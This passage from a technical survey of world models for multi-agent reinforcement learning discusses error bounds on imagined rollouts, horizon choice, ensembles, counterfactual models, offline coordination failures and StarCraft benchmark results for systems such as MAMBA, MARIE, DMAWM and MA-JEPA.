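which is 9,900 times $\epsilon_m$ when γ is 0.99. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. With a model error of 1% and no policy change at all, the bracket comes to 198. The bound then says only that the real return is at least some negative number, which was already known. To guarantee that the real return is within 10 of the predicted one, the model error would have to be below about 0.05% per step.

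The bound is loose partly because it has to cover the worst case, and most errors do far less damage than that. But a small error can still do a lot of harm. For example, a robot might earn 1 per step until it breaks down, which happens with probability 1% per step. A model that leaves out breakdowns predicts a return of 100, while the real return is about 50. The 1% error makes the predicted return about twice the real one, and the bound overstates this gap by a factor of four.

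Janner and colleagues also derived a bound for rollouts that branch off from recorded states and last $k$ steps, as imagined rollouts do. The bracket becomes

$$2 r_{max}\left[ \frac{\gamma^{k+1}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma} \right],$$

where $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the current policy. Model error now costs much less: at 1%, its term is 10 for a 5-step rollout and 30 for a 15-step one. But if the policy has also changed by 1%, the total is about 200 for 5 steps and 202 for 15. Both exceed the largest possible return, so the bound cannot help to choose between the two horizons. Janner and colleagues point out a practical difficulty as well, which is that ordinary training controls the model's error on data from earlier policies, not under the current one.

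*Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, which introduces AORPO, extends the branched bound to several agents by summing the policy changes of all agents and the errors in predicting each opponent. If eight agents each change their policies by 1%, the total change is 8%. The paper's formula lacks the single-agent bound's overall factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it looks much tighter than it should for a sum of discounted rewards.

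### Two comparisons of prediction error

Zhang and colleagues measured how errors grow in MARIE and MAMBA on 3s_vs_5z. They let each system's final policy play 10 battles, drew 1,000 segments at random from the 20 battles, and had both models predict them. MARIE's L1 error, the average absolute difference between the predicted and real numbers in an observation, grew much more slowly with the number of steps than MAMBA's.

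They conclude that the architecture strongly affects long-term accuracy, and they offer this accuracy as an explanation for MARIE's higher win rate on the map. But the higher win rate could also have made MARIE's model more accurate. MARIE won most of its battles there and MAMBA won few, so the two models had learned from very different recordings. MAMBA's model had probably seen few examples of the skilled play that made up half the test. Training both models on the same recordings would separate the effects of architecture and data.

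Zhang and colleagues also cite the theory of Janner and colleagues, which shows that a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. But at MARIE's discount factor of 0.99, a tighter bound can still be far too loose to support any conclusion about win rates. The average L1 error, like reconstruction error, barely changes when the model gets small details wrong, even though those details can decide a battle.

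The evidence for DIMA is a set of images in which Zhang, Li and colleagues compare 15-step predictions by DIMA, MARIE and MAMBA with the real movement in the two-agent Ant task. DIMA's robot stayed close to the real one throughout, while MARIE's and MAMBA's became distorted, in places as early as step 4. The only error curve in the paper's analysis compares DIMA with itself under different agent orders, so it does not measure how much more accurate DIMA is than the other two.

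DIMA's rollouts looked better than MARIE's, but its policy was not clearly better on this task. DIMA's final return was 4,881 and MARIE's was 4,471, with standard deviations of 756 and 553 over four seeds. MAMBA, whose rollouts were also distorted, reached only 1,314. Some distortions evidently affect the policy much more than others, and neither images nor average errors show which ones.

A more direct check would compare the return the model predicts for a policy with the return the policy actually receives. This would also detect the policy exploiting model errors. A test on recorded segments can miss this because the segments may not include the actions the model overrates.

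### Choosing the horizon

Longer rollouts accumulate more error, but shorter ones make the return depend more on the critic. Suppose every step earns the same reward, γ is 0.99, λ is 0.95, and the critic is accurate. The predicted rewards then make up about 10% of the first lambda-return at a horizon of 15 and about 4% at a horizon of 5, and the critic's estimates make up the rest.

Training on 5-step rollouts can still teach plans longer than five steps. The critic learns from rollouts that start at many different moments, so information about a distant reward can travel back a few steps with each round of training. But this takes longer, and it works only if the latent state lets the critic distinguish situations that are likely to lead to reward from those that are not.

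| System | Horizon |
|---|---|
| MAMBA | 15 |
| MARIE | 15, 8 or 5, depending on the map |
| DIMA | 15 |
| MBVD, as run by Zhang and colleagues | 3 |
| DMAWM, as run by Kaplowitz and colleagues | 4 |
| MA-JEPA | 5 |

The two systems from 2026, DMAWM and MA-JEPA, use much shorter rollouts than MAMBA did in 2022, but the architectures also changed, which limits what this comparison can show. Memory limits explain MARIE's shorter horizons, and Zhang and colleagues also list its slow prediction over very long horizons as a limitation.

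A fixed horizon gives every rollout the same length, although the model may be less reliable in some situations than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead ends each rollout before it leaves the region where the model is considered reliable. Under its theory, which resembles the bound above, a policy that improves in the model by more than a certain constant also improves in the real environment. The constant depends on how the region is chosen.

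That method is for a single agent and would be harder to use with a team. Suppose each agent's prediction independently has a 5% chance of becoming unreliable at each step. A single agent's rollout would last 19 steps on average. If an eight-agent rollout had to stop as soon as any agent's prediction became unreliable, it would last about two steps on average.

### Hit and retreat

On 3s_vs_4z and 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers win by repeatedly approaching the Zealots, firing and running away, which players call kiting. MA-JEPA won 74.0% of its battles on 3s_vs_4z, while DMAWM won 95.7%. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe the results on both maps as weak and very uneven, with near-perfect play on some seeds and poor play on others.

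They hypothesize that kiting extends many steps beyond MA-JEPA's 5-step rollouts. They also suspect that the latent state does not consistently capture the sequence of actions.

The rewards in StarCraft make this plausible. A shot earns reward for damage immediately, so even a short rollout includes the benefit of firing. Retreating earns nothing by itself and helps only because the Stalker survives to fire again, perhaps ten steps later. In a five-step rollout, standing still and firing can therefore earn more than retreating, and only the critic's estimate at the end can make retreating look better.

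But the horizon can't be the whole explanation, because DMAWM did better on 3s_vs_4z with rollouts of only 4 steps. Long rollouts don't guarantee success either, since MAMBA used 15 steps in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and reached a median win rate of only 27.7% on the same map. The suspicion about the latent state fits these results better. Testing the role of the horizon would require training MA-JEPA with rollouts of 5, 10 and 15 steps and changing nothing else.

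### Training for accuracy over several steps

MA-JEPA adds a loss that trains the model on its own outputs, which should help if errors grow because the model has never been trained on them. Starting from a recorded moment, the joint model predicts the next embeddings, the local models turn these into latent states, and those states become the input for the next prediction. This continues for five steps, using the recorded joint actions. The loss compares the predictions with the recording at steps 2, 4 and 5.

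Kaplowitz and colleagues limit the computation by using at most eight starting points per batch and cutting the gradients every two steps, so the loss never trains the full five-step chain at once. They give the loss a small weight of 0.1. All their ablations keep this loss, so its contribution is unknown. The recorded actions come from earlier policies, whereas the current policies choose the actions in imagination. The model is therefore trained to recover from its own errors only along paths that the team has already taken.

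An error in one agent's model can also spread to its teammates' models. Wu, Yu and colleagues address this in *Models as Agents* (2023), which introduces MAG. Suppose a Stalker's local model predicts that it has moved slightly too far north, and a Zealot's local model predicts that it still has full health when it is nearly dead. Both errors may add the same amount to a one-step loss, but the health error can change which target every teammate chooses next. All of their models then make predictions from a battle that has diverged from what would really happen.

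MAG reverses the usual roles during a rollout by treating the local models as the agents, with predictions as their actions, and the current policies as the environment that responds to them. Each model can then learn to avoid errors that do a lot of harm later, including to other models' predictions. Wu and colleagues show that this objective is approximately equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on the real return, and they report good results on StarCraft. The method needs more computation than a one-step loss, and its training signal must be updated as the policies change because it depends on them.

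### Shorter rollouts for less predictable agents

AORPO deals with errors in predicting other agents' behaviour. Each agent learns a model of the environment and a separate model of every other agent, which the paper calls opponents even when they cooperate. Some of these will be more accurate than others, so AORPO gives each opponent model its own number of steps:

$$n^j = \left\lfloor k \, \frac{\min_{j'} \epsilon^{j'}}{\epsilon^j} \right\rfloor$$

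Here $k$ is the horizon, $\epsilon^j$ is the error of the model of opponent $j$, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a horizon of 10 and errors of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, the three opponent models run for 10, 5 and 2 steps. For the remaining steps, the agent queries the real opponent for its action in the imagined state.

If all three models ran for the full 10 steps, their errors would add up to 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. With the separate lengths, each model contributes at most 0.2, for a total of at most 0.6. The environment model still runs for all 10 steps, so its errors grow as before.

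The paper tests this on a task where three agents must reach three landmarks. Separate rollout lengths led to less compounding error than using only opponent models, and avoided the drop in performance that those models caused. AORPO also needed fewer interactions between agents than always querying the real opponents, and matched that method's performance at two different horizon settings. These results are reasonable support for the idea, but the task is small.

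AORPO's remedy requires the other agents to report what they would do in simulated states. A teammate's software can do that during training, but a human driver or a rival team won't. Where one algorithm trains the whole team, as in MAMBA or MA-JEPA, it already has every agent's current policy and needs no opponent models. AORPO is therefore most useful when agents train separately but can communicate.

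### Ensembles

AORPO also trains an ensemble, meaning several environment models fitted to different random samples of the data, and picks one model at random for each prediction. The models make similar predictions where there is plenty of data but tend to make different mistakes where there is little, so a policy can't reliably benefit from any one model's mistake.

In the example with 14 equally good actions, the best-looking action appeared 0.51 better than it was. If the policy trains on five models with independent errors, the errors partly average out, and the gap shrinks to about 0.23. Real ensembles gain less because their errors are not independent. All the models learn from the same battles, so they may all overrate a joint action that the team has never tried.

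The AORPO experiments on model usage vary how long the opponent models run, not the size of the ensemble, so they don't measure how much the ensemble contributes. Using an ensemble also multiplies the compute the world model needs. This is practical for small networks that predict a short list of numbers, but less so for MARIE's 10-layer transformer. An ensemble of latent models would need a shared encoder, since otherwise an algorithm could not switch from one model's codes to another's in the middle of a rollout.

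### Editing real trajectories

Several papers from late 2026 try to reduce how much the model has to predict. Their methods take a recorded trajectory and estimate how it would have changed if an agent had acted differently, instead of generating a new trajectory.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use the term counterfactual world model for a model that receives a state, an alternative action and the transition that really occurred, and predicts the outcome of the alternative under the same random events. Their training method compares the real return with the returns of several versions with edited actions. Since all versions share the same random events, their returns differ mainly because of the actions.

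Most of their experiments involve a single agent, but one shows why the idea might suit teams. Each of $K$ agents receives a number $c$ between −10 and 10 and must name it, and all of them receive the same reward:

$$r = -\sum_{i} (c^i - a^i)^2$$

Suppose an agent receives 3 and answers 5, and the whole team's squared errors add up to 60. The agent contributed 4 of that, so if it had answered 3, the total would have been 56. A counterfactual model can learn this subtraction, but an ordinary model has to predict the other agents' errors, which it cannot observe. With eight agents answering at random, the sum of the other seven's squared errors has a standard deviation of about 229, while a perfect answer from the agent would lower the total by about 73 on average.

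Over six trials, the counterfactual models were easier to learn than ordinary ones, even with many agents. Without a model, the method has to try every alternative in the real environment, so one update with eight agents and three alternatives each takes 25 interactions. The learned model reduces this to one, and with it the method beat all the baselines for the same amount of real interaction.

This game is unusually favorable, however, because it lasts one step and each agent's contribution is added to the total. In the example with the three Stalkers, the value of one shot depends entirely on whether the other two also fire. Kim and colleagues prove that their method makes policy updates less noisy than independent simulations do, provided that luck affects returns sufficiently more than the interaction between luck and action does. With four versions of each trajectory, luck's effect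 must be at least 3.8 times as large as the interaction's. From one agent's viewpoint, the teammates' actions are part of the luck, so tasks that require close coordination may not meet this condition.

They also tested the method on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They trained an ordinary diffusion model on recorded play. To edit a transition, they found the random noise from which the model would have generated the real outcome, then ran the model again with the same noise and a different action. The edited images kept the obstacles in place much better than newly imagined ones, with a pixel error of 2.34 against 9.57.

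Over fifteen training runs, policies trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's figure had a standard deviation of 14.1 points, which suggests that a few failed runs account for much of the gap. The obstacles in this game also appear regardless of what the dinosaur does, whereas in StarCraft the Zealots respond to the Stalkers. Changing one action there would soon change the rest of the battle, and the recording would become a less useful guide with every step.

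*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reaches a similar goal with an existing world model and no retraining. If $f(s, a)$ is the model's prediction, the estimated outcome of an alternative action $a'$ is

$$\hat{s}'_{alt} = s'_{real} + f(s, a') - f(s, a).$$

Suppose a boat moved 1.6 metres against a hidden current that the model doesn't include. The model predicts 2.0 metres for the action taken and 3.0 for the alternative. The corrected estimate for the alternative is 1.6 + 3.0 − 2.0 = 2.6 metres. Any error that affects both predictions equally cancels out. On four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation in counterfactual outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

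The method assumes that actions and disturbances act like separate forces over a short time. The paper identifies discontinuities as one case where this assumption fails, and StarCraft has many of them. If a Zealot survived with 5 health points and the alternative action would have done 10 more damage, adding the difference gives a Zealot with −5 health, when it should be dead and no longer attacking.

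*Rollback* (2026) revisits recorded decisions on real robots, in tasks such as extracting a block, tossing a ball and tabletop curling. It goes back to intermediate moments in successful and failed attempts and uses the world model to try other actions from there. The robot then carries out the improved policy, and the new recordings correct the model in the situations this policy reaches. Unlike a counterfactual model, the world model must predict everything that follows the new action, so its errors can grow as in any other rollout.

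## World models trained on recorded data alone

A hospital or a robot company may have years of recordings but no safe way to run half-trained policies. Offline reinforcement learning trains policies on such a fixed dataset. Data collection, the first step of the three-step loop, then happens only once, before training starts, and often under policies that are not worth copying.

As the policies improve, they drift away from the recorded behavior and can reach joint actions that the dataset does not contain. If the model overrates one of those joint actions, no real trial corrects the error before deployment.

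### Common actions, missing combinations

In another version of the doorway example, the team of two delivery robots receives a reward of 1 whenever exactly one of them goes through. In the morning recordings A always goes and B waits, and in the afternoon recordings B goes and A waits. Over the whole day each robot goes in half of the encounters, so the data cover both actions of each robot well, but they include no encounter in which both robots go at the same time.

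Every recorded encounter earned a reward of 1, so a model that always predicts 1 fits the data perfectly. Both robots could learn from that model to go every time, and they would collide at the real doorway. A safeguard that checks each robot's action separately would not help, because going is a common action for both.

Larger teams leave larger gaps. A million recorded steps on 3s5z can contain at most 0.07% of the 1.5 billion joint actions.

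### Why full coverage is not enough

Agents can fail to coordinate even when the data contain every combination of actions. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a game in which two agents each pick left or right and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. In the least favorable of its three datasets, agent 1 goes right 25% of the time and agent 2 goes right 75% of the time, so they match in 37.5% of rounds. All four combinations occur, so a central critic can easily learn the value of each.

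Agents that imitated this dataset scored 0 because each chose its own most common action, and the two actions never matched. MAIQL, a model-free CTDE method, also scored 0 because it conservatively stays close to the recorded actions.

Training each agent to respond best to its partner's recorded behavior doesn't work either. In the data, agent 1 went left 75% of the time and agent 2 went right 75% of the time, so agent 1 learns to go right and agent 2 learns to go left. Each expects a reward of 0.75, but they go in opposite directions and receive nothing. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) finds the same mechanism in a game where two agents choose numbers and receive the product, $R = a_x a_y$. Each agent's update follows the partner's average recorded action. If those averages are 0.5 for x and −0.5 for y, one step of size 1 moves x from 0.1 to −0.4 and y from 0.1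 to 0.6, which lowers the reward from 0.01 to −0.24. The analysis assumes that the agents know the reward function perfectly, so errors in estimating values cannot explain the failure.

In an imagined rollout, an agent plays with its partner's current policy instead of the recorded one. If agent 1 currently goes right 60% of the time, going right earns agent 2 an average of 0.6 and going left earns 0.4. Agent 2 learns to go right more often, which gives agent 1 more reason to do the same. MOMA-PPO, which Barde and colleagues built on this idea, scored 1 on all three datasets.

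*CODA* (2026) supports the diagnosis. In a similar two-player game, its model-free baseline settled on poor joint actions even though the dataset covered the whole action space. *CODA* addresses this with a diffusion model that generates data to fit the current policies.

### Penalizing what the model does not know

MOMA-PPO trains seven models on the recordings and keeps the five that predict held-out data best. Each takes the global state and the joint action and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. The current policies then practice in rollouts that start from recorded states, and MAPPO updates them with a reduced reward:

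$$\tilde r_t = \bar r_t - \lambda_r\, \epsilon_r - \lambda_g\, \epsilon_g$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average of the five predicted rewards and $\epsilon_r$ is their variance. The second penalty, $\epsilon_g$, measures how much the models disagree about the next state and the reward together.

Suppose the models predict rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for a familiar joint action, which have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.005. For an unfamiliar joint action, they predict 2.0, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, which have the same mean but a variance of 1.0. With $\lambda_r = 1$ and no other penalty, the penalized reward is 0.995 for the familiar joint action and 0 for the unfamiliar one.

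Disagreement among the models does not always reveal their errors. At the doorway, all five models could predict a reward of 1 for a double crossing, because every recorded encounter earned 1. They are more likely to disagree about where the two robots end up. In MOMA-PPO's ablations, the reward term was dispensable, but the penalty that includes the next state was necessary.

MOMA-PPO also ends a rollout when $\epsilon_g$ passes a threshold and uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return, so stopping early carries no penalty of its own. A third safeguard clips every predicted value to the range found in the recordings. Without it, the predicted states exploded after a few steps. With all three safeguards, changing the maximum rollout length from 5 to 50 steps made no significant difference.

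### What MOMA-PPO achieved

The harder tests used simulated robots. In one, two agents each control one joint of an arm that has to reach a target. The recordings mix two kinds of expert team, which bend the arm in opposite directions, so the agents have to agree on a direction. When only one agent observed the target, MOMA-PPO scored 1.00, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert reference, and the best model-free method scored 0.84. When both agents observed everything, MOMA-PPO scored 1.07, and the best model-free method with separately acting agents scored 1.04. A model-free method that controlled both joints centrally, and so didn't need agents to agree, also scored 1.07.

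In the other test, four agents each control one leg of the Ant robot. The table gives mean scores over three seeds. "Model-free" means the best model-free method that used only recordings. The last column gives the scores when the true simulator replaces the learned model.

| Observations | Recordings | Model-free | MOMA-PPO | With true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random play | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.17 |
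| Full | Medium skill | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| Full | Expert | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.71 |
| Partial | Random play | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Partial | Medium skill | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Partial | Expert | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Under partial observation, each agent observes only its own leg, except for one that also observes the torso and has to steer the whole robot. Model-free teams ran in circles because the legs in the recordings had never needed this kind of correction. Agents could practice steering in the world model, provided the recordings were varied enough. Agents trained this way on expert recordings, which show little besides good running, scored much lower than those trained on random recordings.

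The last column measures the effect of model error on scores more directly than most of the evidence on MAMBA and its successors does. With random recordings and full observations, using the learned model reduced the team's score to less than half of its potential.

### Weighting instead of penalizing

A reward penalty can do harm if the model already underestimates the reward. *Puzzle it Out* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and samples uncertain transitions less often. Its system, LOGO, predicts the next global state both directly and by deducing it from a prediction of every agent's next observation. The distance between the two predicted states is the uncertainty $u$. LOGO samples each imagined transition with a weight proportional to $e^{C-u}$, where $C$ is a constant and the exponent never drops below zero. If $C$ is 3, a transition with an uncertainty of 0.1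 is about seven times as likely to be sampled as one with an uncertainty of 2.1.

With medium-quality recordings, weighting scored higher than a reward penalty on all three robot tasks: 1,302 against 1,133 on Hopper, 1,436 against 1,245 on Ant, and 2,805 against 2,539 on HalfCheetah. The confidence intervals overlap only on Hopper. LOGO also took about a quarter of an ensemble's prediction time or less. But both routes are trained on the same recordings, so at the doorway they could make the same wrong prediction, as the models in an ensemble could.

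Li and colleagues also show why a world model's accuracy matters more offline. On the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, a conservative model-free method trained on expert recordings reached a return of 16.8. Adding data from MAMBA's world model lowered the return to 15.6, while adding data from LOGO's raised it to 19.1. The drop with MAMBA's data is small enough to be chance, but the data brought no benefit.

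### A Bayesian measure of reliability

MOMA-PPO needs the global state, or observations that together are equivalent to it. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent network to infer a latent global state from all agents' past observations and actions. An ensemble of models then predicts the next latent state, the reward and the observations. In Bayesian terms, each model is one hypothesis about the environment that the recorded data don't rule out.

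Their uncertainty measure, multi-agent posterior information loss (MPIL), is the average KL divergence between the true environment's predictions and those of the ensemble members, taken over the recorded situations. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the measure splits into two parts:

$$\text{MPIL} = \mathcal{L}_{NLL} - \mathcal{H}^\star$$

The first part is the usual negative log-probability loss. The second is the environment's own randomness, which is unknown but does not depend on the model. So if the loss on a fixed validation set falls by 0.4, MPIL also falls by 0.4.

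Refinement works in stages, starting with training the ensemble on one part of the recordings. At each later stage, the ensemble continues training from its current weights on another part and is scored again on the validation set. The process stops once MPIL barely changes or the recordings run out. If MPIL levels off, the model has stopped improving but may still be inaccurate, since MPIL could level off at 2 instead of 0.1.

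Xiong and colleagues prove that the policy's regret, the return it loses compared with the best policy, satisfies

$$\text{Regret} \le 2 R_{max} \sqrt{1 - \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{C \cdot \text{MPIL}}{1-\gamma}\Big)}.$$

Here $R_{max}$ is the largest possible regret, and $C$ is the highest ratio of how often a relevant policy visits a state and joint action to how often that pair appears in the data. If the data lack a joint action that such a policy takes, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the team grows. If eight agents each independently take some action twice as often as in the data, that joint action becomes 256 times as common. With γ at 0.99, the bound would then be tighter than the trivial limit $R_{max}$ only if MPIL were below about 0.00001 nats.

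The experiments used three robots, each controlled by two or three agents, and four kinds of recordings. The method had the highest return in 8 of the 12 settings and came second in the others. On Walker2d with recordings from a whole training run, it scored 63.6 against MOMA-PPO's 26.5, on a scale where 100 is the expert reference. MOMA-PPO scored highest on two HalfCheetah datasets, with 50.1 against 43.3 on one of them. Plain imitation scored highest on expert recordings of Hopper and Walker2d, with 106.0 against 85.4 on Walker2d.

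The paper shows the effect of refinement only on the Walker2d robot. There, staged training generally gave lower prediction error than training on the same 500,000 steps at once, with the largest improvement on a validation set that mixed all four kinds of recordings. Returns rose on all four datasets. Both methods used the same amount of data, but the staged models may have trained for longer, which could explain some of the gain.

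Two details limit what can be concluded from the returns. The agents' observations together made up the robot's full recorded state, so the latent state never had to recover anything hidden from the whole team. Policy training also used single-step rollouts and a conservative loss, even though the paper contrasts its approach with conservative policy learning. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the success comes from refinement and how much from these familiar precautions.

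### Inferring the reward as well

Recordings do not always include rewards. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents Learning before Interaction (LBI), a system that infers them. The researchers collected battles on ten SMAC maps with two exploration methods, then converted each recorded state into an image and each battle into a written task description. They trained a transformer to predict the next image tokens, state and observations from the description, the history and the joint action.

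A second transformer infers rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Training raises the predicted rewards of demonstrations and lowers those of a policy trained to maximize them. Even lost battles can serve as demonstrations, because the description states how much health the enemies had left at the end, and a loss shows how to reach that result. A user can then ask for the desired result, in which every enemy is dead.

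Policies practice in the model with a correction that keeps them near the recorded behavior:

$$r_t^i - \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)}{q(a_t^i \mid \text{history},\, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^{i-1})}$$

The reference $q$ is the transformer's prediction of what the recorded agents would do. The transformer predicts their actions in order, each conditioned on the earlier ones, so in the doorway example it can give B a near-zero probability of going if A goes. This penalizes both agents going at once, a combination missing from the data, even though each action is common on its own.

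LBI won 96.0% of its battles on MMM2 and 87.5% on corridor, where the best imitation baselines won 54.3% and 69.9%. It beat both baselines on eight of ten maps absent from its training data, though its win rates across the ten ranged from 18% to 98%. Replacing the inferred rewards with SMAC's own lowered the average return from 19.5 to 16.7 on training maps and from 18.5 to 14.1 on unseen ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that SMAC's reward for damage is a poor guide to the best policy. Removing the images lowered the return only from 18.9 to 18.6.

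### Video models with several players

The largest models of this kind generate video. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (July 2026) described a model of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. They recorded 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches in which copies of one bot drove all four cars, and trained the model on each player's video and key presses.

A frozen image network and a small trained layer compress each view into ten latent frames per second. From the past frames and all four players' actions, a diffusion transformer with 5 billion parameters predicts the next latent frame of all four views together. A decoder turns the result into video at 20 frames per second, on a single graphics card.

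To limit compounding error, training adds a different amount of noise to each frame, so the model learns to handle imperfect inputs. Hu and colleagues used smaller single-player models to compare this method with training on clean past frames. After four seconds, the distance between generated and real images (FID, lower is better) was 10.7 with the noise and 32.5 without it. With the noise, FID stayed nearly flat for five minutes.

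A model can generate realistic video that doesn't respond to the player's controls. To test for this, another network tries to detect from the video which keys the player pressed. Its precision on generated video is divided by its precision on real video that has passed through the same compression, so the ideal ratio is 1. The measured ratio was 0.91, and it was lower for keys that the bots rarely used. It kept rising with more training data after image quality had leveled off, so image quality is a poor measure of a simulator. These ratios come from single-player models, so they don't test whether the four-player model assigns each key press to the right car.

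The remaining failures would mislead a policy. A ball at rest tends to start rolling towards a goal, because the ball is seldom at rest in the recordings. In about forty minutes of human play, the player's car boosted around 80 times without the player pressing the boost key. This happened most clearly at kickoff, when the bots nearly always boost, because the model has learned part of the bots' policy as if it were a rule of the game.

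Hu and colleagues do not report training a policy inside MIRA. The model predicts only latent frames, so training agents in it would require adding a reward and a signal that the match has ended. Taking the reward from the on-screen score would be risky because the score is sometimes wrong just after a goal. The researchers present the model as a step towards training interacting agents and have released the data and code.

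The company Odyssey makes a stronger claim about its own multi-agent model, Agora-1. In *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience*, a post on the company's site, Guzel (2026) writes that "policies can be trained entirely inside it" and may then generalize to new opponents. The post gives no results for such a policy and does not mention whether Agora-1 predicts rewards. Its one demonstration of a team learning to fight, on SMACv2, ran in StarCraft II itself. Guzel also lists stable training against a changing population of opponents as an unsolved problem.

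## What the benchmark comparisons show

In September 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA with another recent world model, DMAWM, and three model-free methods on eight StarCraft maps. Every method could take the same number of steps in the real game. The table gives the mean percentage of battles won, with the standard deviation across training runs in parentheses. MAT, a model-free method, uses a transformer to choose the agents' actions one after another.

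| Map | Steps | MAT | QMIX | MAPPO | DMAWM | MA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100k | 51.3 (27.1) | 13.7 (7.4) | 100.0 (0.0) | 95.7 (5.9) | 97.3 (2.5) |
| 2s3z | 100k | 16.5 (9.2) | 31.3 (24.5) | 8.0 (2.6) | 88.0 (7.0) | 78.7 (14.5) |
| 8m | 100k | 26.0 (22.6) | 83.0 (10.1) | 65.7 (33.1) | 92.0 (4.6) | 92.0 (1.0) |
| MMM | 100k | 0.0 (0.0) | 3.0 (2.6) | 20.7 (17.0) | 90.0 (4.6) | 91.0 (3.0) |
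| so_many_baneling | 100k | 32.0 (24.3) | 21.7 (18.0) | 77.0 (7.2) | 99.5 (0.7) | 95.0 (6.1) |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100k | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 95.7 (2.3) | 74.0 (7.5) |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200k | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 75.3 (8.9) | 78.3 (9.5) |
| corridor | 400k | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.0 (44.9) | 66.0 (3.5) |

On the last three maps, the model-free methods won no test battles, while both world models won at least half on average. On 2s_vs_1sc, by contrast, MAPPO won every battle. That map has only two agents and 49 joint actions, so a model-free method can master it within 100,000 steps, which leaves little room for a world model to reduce the training needed.

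Neither world model is clearly better overall. MA-JEPA has the best or equal-best mean on four of the eight maps, but DMAWM has a slightly higher average across all eight, at 85.8% against 84.0%. The gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs would explain only on 3s_vs_4z, where DMAWM leads by 22 points.

On corridor, DMAWM's spread matters more than its mean, and MA-JEPA was more consistent. Three DMAWM runs that won 0%, 64% and 86% of their battles would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation, but so would runs that won 14%, 36% and 100%. If one run failed completely, the other two may have done about as well as MA-JEPA or better.

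Each method also had at most three runs, and some means come from only two. Each run included 100 test battles, so its win rate is a whole-number percentage, and means such as 99.5% and 16.5% are possible only with two runs. The table also omits 3s_vs_5z, where Kaplowitz and colleagues mention weak and uneven results, so the eight-map average probably overstates MA-JEPA's performance.

DMAWM's scores are more convincing than most because a rival team produced them. *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, which introduced DMAWM, reports faster convergence and better final performance than earlier methods. When Kaplowitz and colleagues ran the released code, it performed about as well as their own system.

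### Baselines built for longer runs

The zeros in the model-free columns are partly due to how Kaplowitz and colleagues set up those methods. QMIX starts by choosing all its actions at random and lowers the share of random actions to 5% over 100,000 steps. That is the whole training budget on six of the eight maps, so more than half of the training actions there were random. Deihim and colleagues, who introduced MATWM, had a similar problem on easy maps. They took QMIX's settings from the MARIE paper, where the random share falls over 50,000 steps, but cut the training budget on those maps to 50,000 steps.

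MAPPO collected 3,200 steps before each round of updates, so it had only 31 rounds in 100,000 steps. With at most 15 updates per round, it made fewer than 500 updates in total. MATWM trained after every real step once it had collected the first 1,000, so it had 49,000 rounds of training in 50,000 real steps.

These settings suit runs of several million steps. In the shorter benchmark runs, some of the world models' advantage probably comes from updating more often. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because on the corridor map QMIX had another 300,000 steps after its random phase ended and still won no games.

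### Progress since 2022

Egorov and Shpilman reported in 2022 that MAMBA needed up to an order of magnitude fewer real interactions than the best model-free methods. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested MARIE and MAMBA on 13 SMAC maps with budgets of 100,000 to 400,000 steps and four runs per method. Median win rates averaged 76.9% for MARIE, 60.7% for MAMBA and 38.9% for QPLEX, the best model-free method.

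The largest improvement since then is on 2c_vs_64zg, the map with 70 actions per agent. With the same 200,000 steps, MAMBA won 7.7% of its battles and MARIE won 23.6%, while DMAWM and MA-JEPA both won more than 75%. On corridor, the win rate rose from 21.1% for MAMBA to 47.1% for MARIE and 66.0% for MA-JEPA. The older figures are medians and the newer ones are means, but that can hardly explain the large gap on 2c_vs_64zg.

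On MMM, where ten units of three types fight an identical army, QPLEX won 88.4% of games, compared with 45.0% for MAMBA and 25.0% for MARIE. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the map mainly requires short-term cooperation, so long predictions help little. DMAWM and MA-JEPA later won about 90% with rollouts of only 4 and 5 steps, which fits this explanation. However, QPLEX's standard deviation was 35 points, so its lead over MAMBA is uncertain.

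### Half the usual budget

Deihim and colleagues limited the easy maps to 50,000 steps because several methods already reached 100% at the usual 100,000. Three harder maps got 200,000. Over 12 maps, with four runs each, the average median win rates were:

| Method | Uses a world model | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATWM | Yes | 61.1 |
| MARIE | Yes | 57.1 |
| MAMBA | Yes | 45.4 |
| QPLEX | No | 24.3 |
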